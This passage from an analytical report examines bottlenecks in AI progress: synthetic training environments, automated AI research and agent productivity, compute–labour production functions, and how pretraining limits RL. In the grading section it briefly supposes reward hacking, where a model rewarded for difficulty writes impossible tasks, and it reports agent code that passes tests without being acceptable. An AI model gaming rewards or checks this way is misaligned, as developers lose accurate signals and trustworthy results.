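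*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released nine months later, makes the stronger claim that essentially all its post-training gains came from larger, more varied and easier-to-check sets of synthetic tasks and environments. DeepSeek kept to standard training methods, so the result shows that it didn't need new algorithms. But it also increased RL compute, so the result can't show that tasks mattered more than compute. Groups of agents now do most of the work of building these tasks and environments. One agent designs a coding task, another sets it up, several try to solve it, and separate agents inspect and repair it. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding it when they are difficult and correct, although it calls this ability "far from perfect".

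Other teams have shown that generating environments can be cheap. *SynthTools* (2025) reports 6,800 environments and 79,925 checkable tasks, all produced by language models, which also simulate the tools. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports that four methods each used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. Even if every token were billed at Grok 4's output price, each environment would cost less than 50 cents. The final set excluded about half of the task folders that each method created.

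Automation works best when a problem is easier to make than to solve. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into working code, where the builder knows the right answer because it has the original. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method: agents break a computer system so that other agents can practise repairing it. Developers can also renew old tasks. According to *IQuest-Q1* (2026), its developers gave verified environments new instructions, added faults and made them harder, so they didn't have to start again each time a task stopped being useful.

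A task can look harder without requiring much more reasoning. *ProgAgent* (2026) enlarged the databases and files in its environments while keeping each task's tools the same. When the DeepSeek V4 Pro model had to call the tools one at a time, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 95 to 42 percent. When it could write a program to call them, its success rate stayed above 87 percent even in the largest environments. The extra files tested the model's ability to work through a clumsy interface more than its reasoning, and a better interface removed most of the difficulty.

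Older environments also lose value when new ones are cheap to generate. ChinaTalk notes that a developer might eventually be better off having GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides than buying one. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell each environment to as many customers as they can before it goes out of date. Those sales help developers that are behind, because they can buy environments the leaders have already tested.

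### Grading, long tasks and work without clear answers

Automated builders have trouble telling a hard task from a broken one, because the model fails both. If DeepSeek rewarded its model for difficulty alone, the model could most easily earn a high reward by writing impossible tasks. Keeping only tasks that some model has solved prevents this, but it also discards good ones. A task that a model solves 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of going unsolved in DeepSeek's test of 100 attempts. The filter discards harder tasks more often, and those are the ones a frontier developer needs most.

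Inspection by other models helps, but models trained on similar data may miss the same errors as the builder. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the grader will reward the wrong behaviour, and more agents of the same kind won't catch the mistake. DeepSeek rechecks its tasks whenever a new training run uses them, so the work of checking continues after the tasks are built.

Long tasks make this harder. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step job in 12 percent of attempts and a 40-step job in only 1.5 percent, which is below the level Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. A developer can give credit for finishing part of the job, but then it needs a reliable grader for each part. The computing cost rises too. If rollouts grew another fivefold, to 2.5 million tokens, one group of 64 would cost $2,400 on Mechanize's assumptions, as much as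 all five runs cost before.

Some tasks can't run entirely on computers. Kourabi and Patel report that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. Attempting one experiment 64 times would cost $32,000 at $500 per attempt. Automated labs may speed up the work and make results more consistent, but cells still take time to grow.

For much office work, no short program can recognise a good answer. A slide presentation can contain every required fact and still be confusing, and code can pass every test and still be badly designed. Builders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model applies. For slides, a supplier might hire consultants and designers to write the rubric. Kourabi and Patel found in January that people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to automate the work. Mechanize says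 that part of its purpose is to address long tasks without clear criteria for success, but this doesn't mean it has a dependable way to grade them.

*QUEST* (2026) offers some evidence that models can help here. Its developers generated research tasks along with branching sets of criteria, then trained agents to find facts and write reports with citations. They report that their largest model, with 35 billion parameters, approached or beat closed commercial agents on eight benchmarks. Facts and citations are easier to check than judgement or taste, so the method may not work as well for writing a business plan or a novel.

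Building training environments for specialised industries still depends on people who know the work. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which presents a model for engineering, describes an automated pipeline for semiconductor tasks, built because training data from industrial workflows was scarce. The pipeline turns work scenarios into environments and tasks, but experts have to review the scenarios first. The team also applied the same method to game development, with good results.

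Spending in late 2026 suggests that developers still needed human experts, although automation had changed what they bought from them. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spent three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude contractors, whom Mercor was paying more than $4 million a day.

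## The case that automated research sets the pace

AI systems have partly taken over several jobs from their developers, including building training tasks, writing code, repairing failed training runs, preparing data and running experiments. On the fourth view, this automated research sets the pace because it shortens every stage of a project and because each new model is more useful for building the next.

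Anthropic makes the strongest argument that automated research sets the pace. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI agents are already good at most of that. Anthropic concludes that progress would keep speeding up even if AI never learned to choose good research questions, because choosing them is only a small part of the work.

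In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What agents can and can't speed up

Agents probably save the most time during preparation, when researchers write code for trial runs and interpret the results. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a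 fourfold speed-up. The starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement, so a frontier training run is unlikely to become 52 times faster.

Experiments still need chips to run. If agents prepare ten experiments in the time a person took to prepare one, but the company has enough chips to run only three, the other seven wait. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

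Pretraining is harder to shorten. A run that needs a fixed number of operations takes the same time on the same chips and code, whether people or agents supervise it. Agents can reduce the time lost to faults, though. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to one debugging setting in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. If six failures each stopped a four-month run for two or three days, faster repairs would save about two weeks. Agents can also help find algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations, which would shorten the run further.

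In post-training, agents can build tasks and graders, but the model still has to generate its rollouts, which take longer as tasks grow. In testing, agents can run the automated checks, but the pace of outside experts' work, biology trials and government reviews doesn't depend on the agents.

A model can also help its successor by freeing chips for experiments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut serving costs by 20 percent by improving the software that serves its models. For the hypothetical company that used 50,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers, the same saving would free 10,000 chips and let it run a third more experiments.

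The effect on release dates depends on which stage is longest. In the hypothetical schedule, halving preparation and cutting post-training by a third would shorten a new-base project from 11 months to 8.5. A new base model would still appear every 4 months, because pretraining would still take 4 months. A derived release would take 3 months instead of 4. Automated research would therefore first make derived releases more frequent, unless it also made pretraining more efficient.

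### What the developers measure

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. Results varied widely by type of task. The figures below for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

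| Type of task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% |

If training environments are the bottleneck, the 29 percent figure matters most, because agents help least with the work that limits progress. A low success rate matters less when a developer can easily check the results and discard the failures, as DeepSeek does, but checking is often the hard part.

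Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement in these percentages may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or they may have started delegating harder tasks, which would lower it.

Use of agents grew much faster than their success rates. By October each researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour workdays' worth of agent work a day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at customer prices, and the top 10% used at least $23,000 worth. Capabilities didn't speed up nearly as much. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since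 late 2024. The comparison mixes two versions of the index, and much of the growth in agent use was too recent to have had its full effect.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind both models. Agents also need a lot of supervision on longer work. In the six months covered by OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

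Anthropic measures how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on Slack messages and other internal documents and graded the work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished or how much it contributed to a better model.

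Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the test shows improvement between models but can't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

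In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents were very good at improving a score, which is a large part of AI research, but people had to choose a worthwhile problem and write the scoring criteria.

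Google DeepMind was more sceptical in October, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published in late November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both could be true if progress would have slowed without that help. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing an impression, while the October report was based on a measurement.

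### Whether real work lags behind the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the developers' own figures undermine forecasts of imminent automation. Many such forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Forecasters often estimate it from a model's capability index. Naam calculates that on real work, agents reach 80 percent success only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from the index are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

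Part of the gap was expected, because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and it knew that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a gap of three to four times, which is two doublings at most. If horizons double every four months, real work is about eight months behind the benchmark. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, but argues that this gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

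The 80 percent horizon is sensitive to small changes in success rates, however. OpenAI's success rate falls only from 46 to 35 percent when tasks become twice as long, a drop of a little over a third in the odds of success. If the odds fall by the same proportion for short tasks, raising success on 16-minute tasks from 80 to 86 percent would double the horizon. Small errors in judging success, or slightly harder requests from researchers, could therefore hide a lot of progress or create the appearance of it.

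Agents also don't have to be 80 percent reliable to save time. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 46 percent of the time. If a researcher spends 15 minutes describing the task and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand when the agent fails, the average time is

0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours,

so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. But if describing and checking take 83 minutes, the researcher gains nothing. The cost of review can matter as much as the agent's success rate, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

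Independent evidence shows that agents' work often looks finished but isn't good enough. In a March study included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests. Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over unsupervised, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that supervised agents already speed up research. Naam also acknowledges METR's judgement that AI-assisted research probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

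### Why progress can speed up less than researchers do

Even if agents made researchers ten times as productive, models might not improve ten times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights it is

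Y = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is research output, L is research labour (including the work of agents), and K is experiment compute, each measured relative to its starting level. The elasticity σ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2/(1/L + 1/K).

With ten times the labour and the same compute, output is 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.8 times the starting level. However much labour the company adds, 1/L stays above zero, so output stays below twice the starting level. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the square root of L × K, and ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output.

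| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | just under 2 | 10 | 30 |

The elasticity is low if researchers can test an idea only by training something large, because extra ideas then have to wait for chips. It's high if they can replace big experiments with better theory, careful selection or small trials whose results hold at full scale. The elasticity hardly matters if labour doubles, but it matters a great deal if labour grows a hundredfold.

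A low elasticity also changes which input is the bottleneck. At σ = 0.5 and ten times the original labour, doubling the labour again would raise output only from 1.8 to 1.9 times its original level, while doubling the compute instead would raise it to 3.3 times. Successful automation could therefore make chips the bottleneck, and OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other constraints ease. Its staff already seem to value chips highly. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, they said they would give up a median of 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. If a team's output falls in proportion to its headcount, the 40 percent figure implies that agents make each researcher about 1.7 times as productive.

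Automated research needs compute to run experiments, run the agents and train new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate demands, any of which could become a bottleneck, as could human labour for the parts of research that agents can't do. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for parallel research efforts duplicating one another, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

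### Estimates from what companies have spent

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should buy a lot more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages. If it can't, the mix should change little. Their basic equation is

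ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They found an elasticity of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute would make companies use about six times as much of it per employee. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. This is research compute divided by training compute, so if training compute grows tenfold, research compute must also grow tenfold to keep the number of experiments the same. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

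The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. A unit of compute became far cheaper over the decade, but frontier models grew so quickly that a single frontier experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This means they were replacing labour with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or paying more for something labour couldn't replace if experiments were getting more expensive.

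Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate of about zero could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes.

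In the equal-weights formula, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output at an elasticity of 2.58, 2.9 times at 0.89, and no increase at zero. The data are therefore compatible with almost any answer to the question that matters most for this view, which is how much extra labour would raise research output. The elasticity probably also varies by type of research, since tuning a program that serves models takes few chips, while testing a new network design for pretraining may take thousands.

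The same elasticity decides whether progress could feed on itself without new chips. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the combined output of labour and compute, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder, and λ allows for duplicated effort. Once AI can replace human researchers completely, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI, so labour grows with A. If the elasticity is above 1, F eventually grows along with A, and progress accelerates without limit as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, F reaches a ceiling, and progress accelerates without limit only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because progress would then accelerate without limit even with a fixed number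 of human researchers. A company can still speed up a lot before it reaches the ceiling.

### From lines of code to research speed

There is more direct evidence on researchers' productivity today. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a METR note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates how much the eightfold increase raises research productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has become faster, the simplest production function gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

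The elasticity in this calculation is between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, and it hardly affects the answer. If the two are hard to substitute, people spend the time they save on other work, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding itself must have become enormously faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding would be 23 times faster and take up 17 percent of their time. With an elasticity of 2, it would be about 5 times faster and take up 83 percent. The gain in research is 2.75 times in one case and 2.91 in the other. Near an elasticity of 1, the effect of changing it is proportional to

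(ln M)²/2 − ln M,

where M is the increase in code. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

The quality of the code matters much more. If agents speed up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Applying that figure as well lowers the gain to about 2 times. Researchers may also be writing code simply because it has become easy or enjoyable. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, which seems reasonable as long as people still spend their time where it helps research most.

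Survey estimates of how much AI raises researchers' output vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it's unclear what such a number means. One reading is that the company would be equally well off without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one.

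Respondents to a broader survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how unreliable such impressions are. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) also studied records of 5,305 coding sessions by seven staff members and estimated that AI had let them finish tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. That range covers only the tasks they chose to give an agent, so it isn't an estimate of the gain across all their work.

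Compute limits how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by 1.8 times, and making them 2.5 times as productive speeds it up by about 1.7 times. These results are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. Doubling it would require researchers to become 3.5 times as productive. The rule assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1, and a lower elasticity would require a larger productivity gain.

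Compute is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year. By the same rule, that would multiply research speed by 1.6 each year even if agents never improved. If in two years a company had eight times the compute and researchers who were 3.5 times as productive, its research would go about five times as fast. AI labour would contribute a factor of two and compute a factor of 2.5.

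## How far pretraining choices limit later training

Whether people or agents do the research, a developer must choose between building a new base model and doing more RL on its existing one. In the hypothetical schedule, a new base model takes 11 months to reach the public and a derived release takes 4. If RL can keep adding abilities to an existing base model, developers will mostly make derived releases, and their pace will depend on training environments and RL compute. But more RL will eventually stop helping if it can only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and the pace will then depend on pretraining.

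### Choices that are hard to reverse

A developer makes several decisions before or during pretraining, and some cost far more to change than others.

| Choice | Effect on later training | How to change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Sets the cost of each rollout | Usually a new pretraining run |
| Tokenizer (the list of words and word pieces that the model reads and writes) | Sets how much text a token holds | Retrain the layers that read and write tokens, then adapt the rest |
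| Context length (how much text the model can handle at once) | Limits the length of a rollout | Extend it in mid-training |
| Data mixture | Affects which skills RL can build on | Add the missing data in mid-training |
| Length of training | Affects quality, and possibly how well the model takes to fine-tuning | Train for longer, or return to an earlier saved copy |

Of the pretraining choices, a mistake in model size limits later training the most. For the hypothetical model that used 100 billion parameters per token, 64 rollouts on each of 10,000 tasks took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A model that used 300 billion would need three times as much compute per rollout, so the same compute would allow only 21 rollouts per task. If the smaller model solves a hard task 1 percent of the time, it has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts. To have the same chance in 21, the larger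 model must solve the task about 3 percent of the time, three times as often as the smaller one.

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which eases this trade-off by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. The developer can then enlarge the model without adding much computation per token, but needs chips with enough memory to hold all the parameters. The developer still has to choose the design before pretraining.

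### What many attempts reveal about a base model

The best-known evidence that the base model is the limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models and gave both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

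pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time usually looks unable to solve it. But the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent, so its pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) is about 92 percent.

The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results, although most of the models in those tests had some fine-tuning before RL.

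RL can raise a model's average score yet leave it solving fewer problems when it gets many attempts at each. For example, a hypothetical model might solve problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time before RL. Afterwards, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before RL | Average pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
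| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

RL can make a model lose the ability to solve problem B because the model seldom succeeds on it during training. With eight rollouts per group, as in Yue and colleagues' training runs, a model that solves B 1 percent of the time fails every attempt in 92 percent of groups. Training on easier problems also makes the model favour methods that work on those, and it may stop trying the unusual method that B needs. In Yue and colleagues' runs, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

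Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt used valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

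The base model also assigned a high probability to solutions written by its RL-trained version, which suggests that it could already use the methods in them. That test used only two problems. The pass@k results are stronger evidence because they cover several model families and kinds of task.

### Why the limit may not hold back progress

Even if a base model limits what RL can achieve, a developer can keep improving the model for a long time before reaching that limit. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six different RL algorithms and compared its first-attempt success rate with the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. On held-out problems similar to the training ones, the gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points across the algorithms. Since the choice of algorithm made so little difference, narrowing the gap much further would probably have required better tasks,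 longer training or a new kind of method.

Closing that gap is valuable in itself. A correct answer among 256 attempts helps a customer only if someone can tell which one it is. That's easy for a math problem with a known answer, but a lawyer who receives 256 contracts, only one of them sound, still has most of the work to do.

The difference between making an old skill reliable and teaching a new one is also less clear in long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the job about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02 percent. If RL raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it finishes the job 36 percent of the time. RL has then created a new ability as measured by pass@k, even though it has only made the model more consistent at each step. But the developer would have to start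 with shorter parts of the job, because one success in a million attempts is too few to learn from.

Most of the problems in the 2025 study were short. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL may have failed to add new reasoning because the models didn't explore enough or didn't interact with an environment over many turns. They also left open whether much more RL would make a model outperform its base model. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

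Longer training has given more encouraging results on some tasks. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks on which the base models were very weak, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) The paper also cites experiments in which RL taught models to combine functions in ways the base model couldn't handle. These results may differ from those on ordinary school and competition mathematics because such mathematics is common in pretraining data and the synthetic tasks aren't.

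### Tasks just beyond the base model's reach

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a developer used in pretraining, so it is hard for them to tell whether RL taught a model a new skill or drew out one it had already learned. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on program-generated arithmetic problems. They controlled the number of operations in each problem and the story around it, such as animals in a zoo. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't help.

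They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on problems from different ranges of difficulty:

| Problems used in testing | Result of RL |
|---|---|
| 2–10 operations, as in pretraining | Better on the first attempt, no gain in 128 attempts |
| 11–14 operations, just beyond pretraining | Gains in 128 attempts after RL on problems of this difficulty |
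| 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved | Gains in 128 attempts after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |

The first row matches what Yue and colleagues saw on mathematics benchmarks, and the other two match the more hopeful results. RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percent when the training tasks were slightly too hard for the base model. The gains disappeared when the tasks were far too hard or when pretraining had already covered them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, much like those Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a paper of June 2026, examines the related idea of ordering tasks by difficulty.

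A second experiment tested how much exposure to a setting a model needs in pretraining before RL can transfer skills to it. In pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. RL then trained it on long and short problems from both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL couldn't transfer the model's skills to it. With 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 percent.

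If the same proportion applied to a frontier model, RL could build on a small amount of basic material in each field. GPT-6 Astra's text data contains at least 10 trillion tokens. One percent of 10 trillion is 100 billion, as many tokens as one of Olmo 3's mid-training runs used. But the absolute amount may matter more than the share, and a much larger model may need fewer examples. The experiment used one narrow kind of problem, so its 1 percent threshold is a poor guide to how much law or biology a frontier model needs.

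In both experiments, the base model needs elementary skills and some chance of success on slightly harder tasks, but it doesn't need to have seen the hard tasks in pretraining. A developer that covers many fields thinly in pretraining can therefore put off more decisions until RL.

### Why the same RL works better on some base models

The same RL can improve two base models of the same size by very different amounts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) used RL to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

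Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. RL can reinforce a habit only if it appears in successful attempts, so it had little to reinforce in Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, with over 20 times as many parameters, showed more of these habits than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues then gave the small Llama model examples of the missing habits before starting RL. It caught up with Qwen, and did better in some versions of the experiment. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they included checking and backtracking. Replacing the examples with meaningless tokens of the same length left the model at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone didn't help.

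Because those examples came from Countdown itself, they might have taught the model habits that were useful only there. Gandhi and colleagues next continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama again improved as much as Qwen under RL. Zhang and colleagues report that *OctoThinker* reached a similar result with mid-training on structured reasoning data.

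The original difference between the models therefore came from pretraining, but correcting it didn't require a new base model. This is encouraging for a developer whose base model responds badly to RL. However, Countdown tests a small set of habits that are easy to recognise and add. A few examples of checking and backtracking probably won't help a model that lacks the knowledge to understand a field.

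### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

A base model can also become harder to adapt as its pretraining continues. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested saved copies of OLMo-1B, an earlier and much smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model kept improving as pretraining went from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after both versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion version on a test of instruction-following and about 2 percent worse on general benchmarks. It performed about as well as the copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

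The longer-trained models seem more fragile. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of small models, the same noise did more damage to those that had trained for longer. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this fragility, but after some point the damage grew faster than the benefit. Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Smaller changes to the parameters did less harm, but also made it harder for the model to learn the new task.

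The original comparison may be flawed because all the OLMo copies came from one training run. The step size shrank during that run, so later copies differed from earlier ones in more than the number of tokens. The effect remained in the controlled experiments, where each model had its own complete step-size schedule, but these models had only 15 to 90 million parameters.

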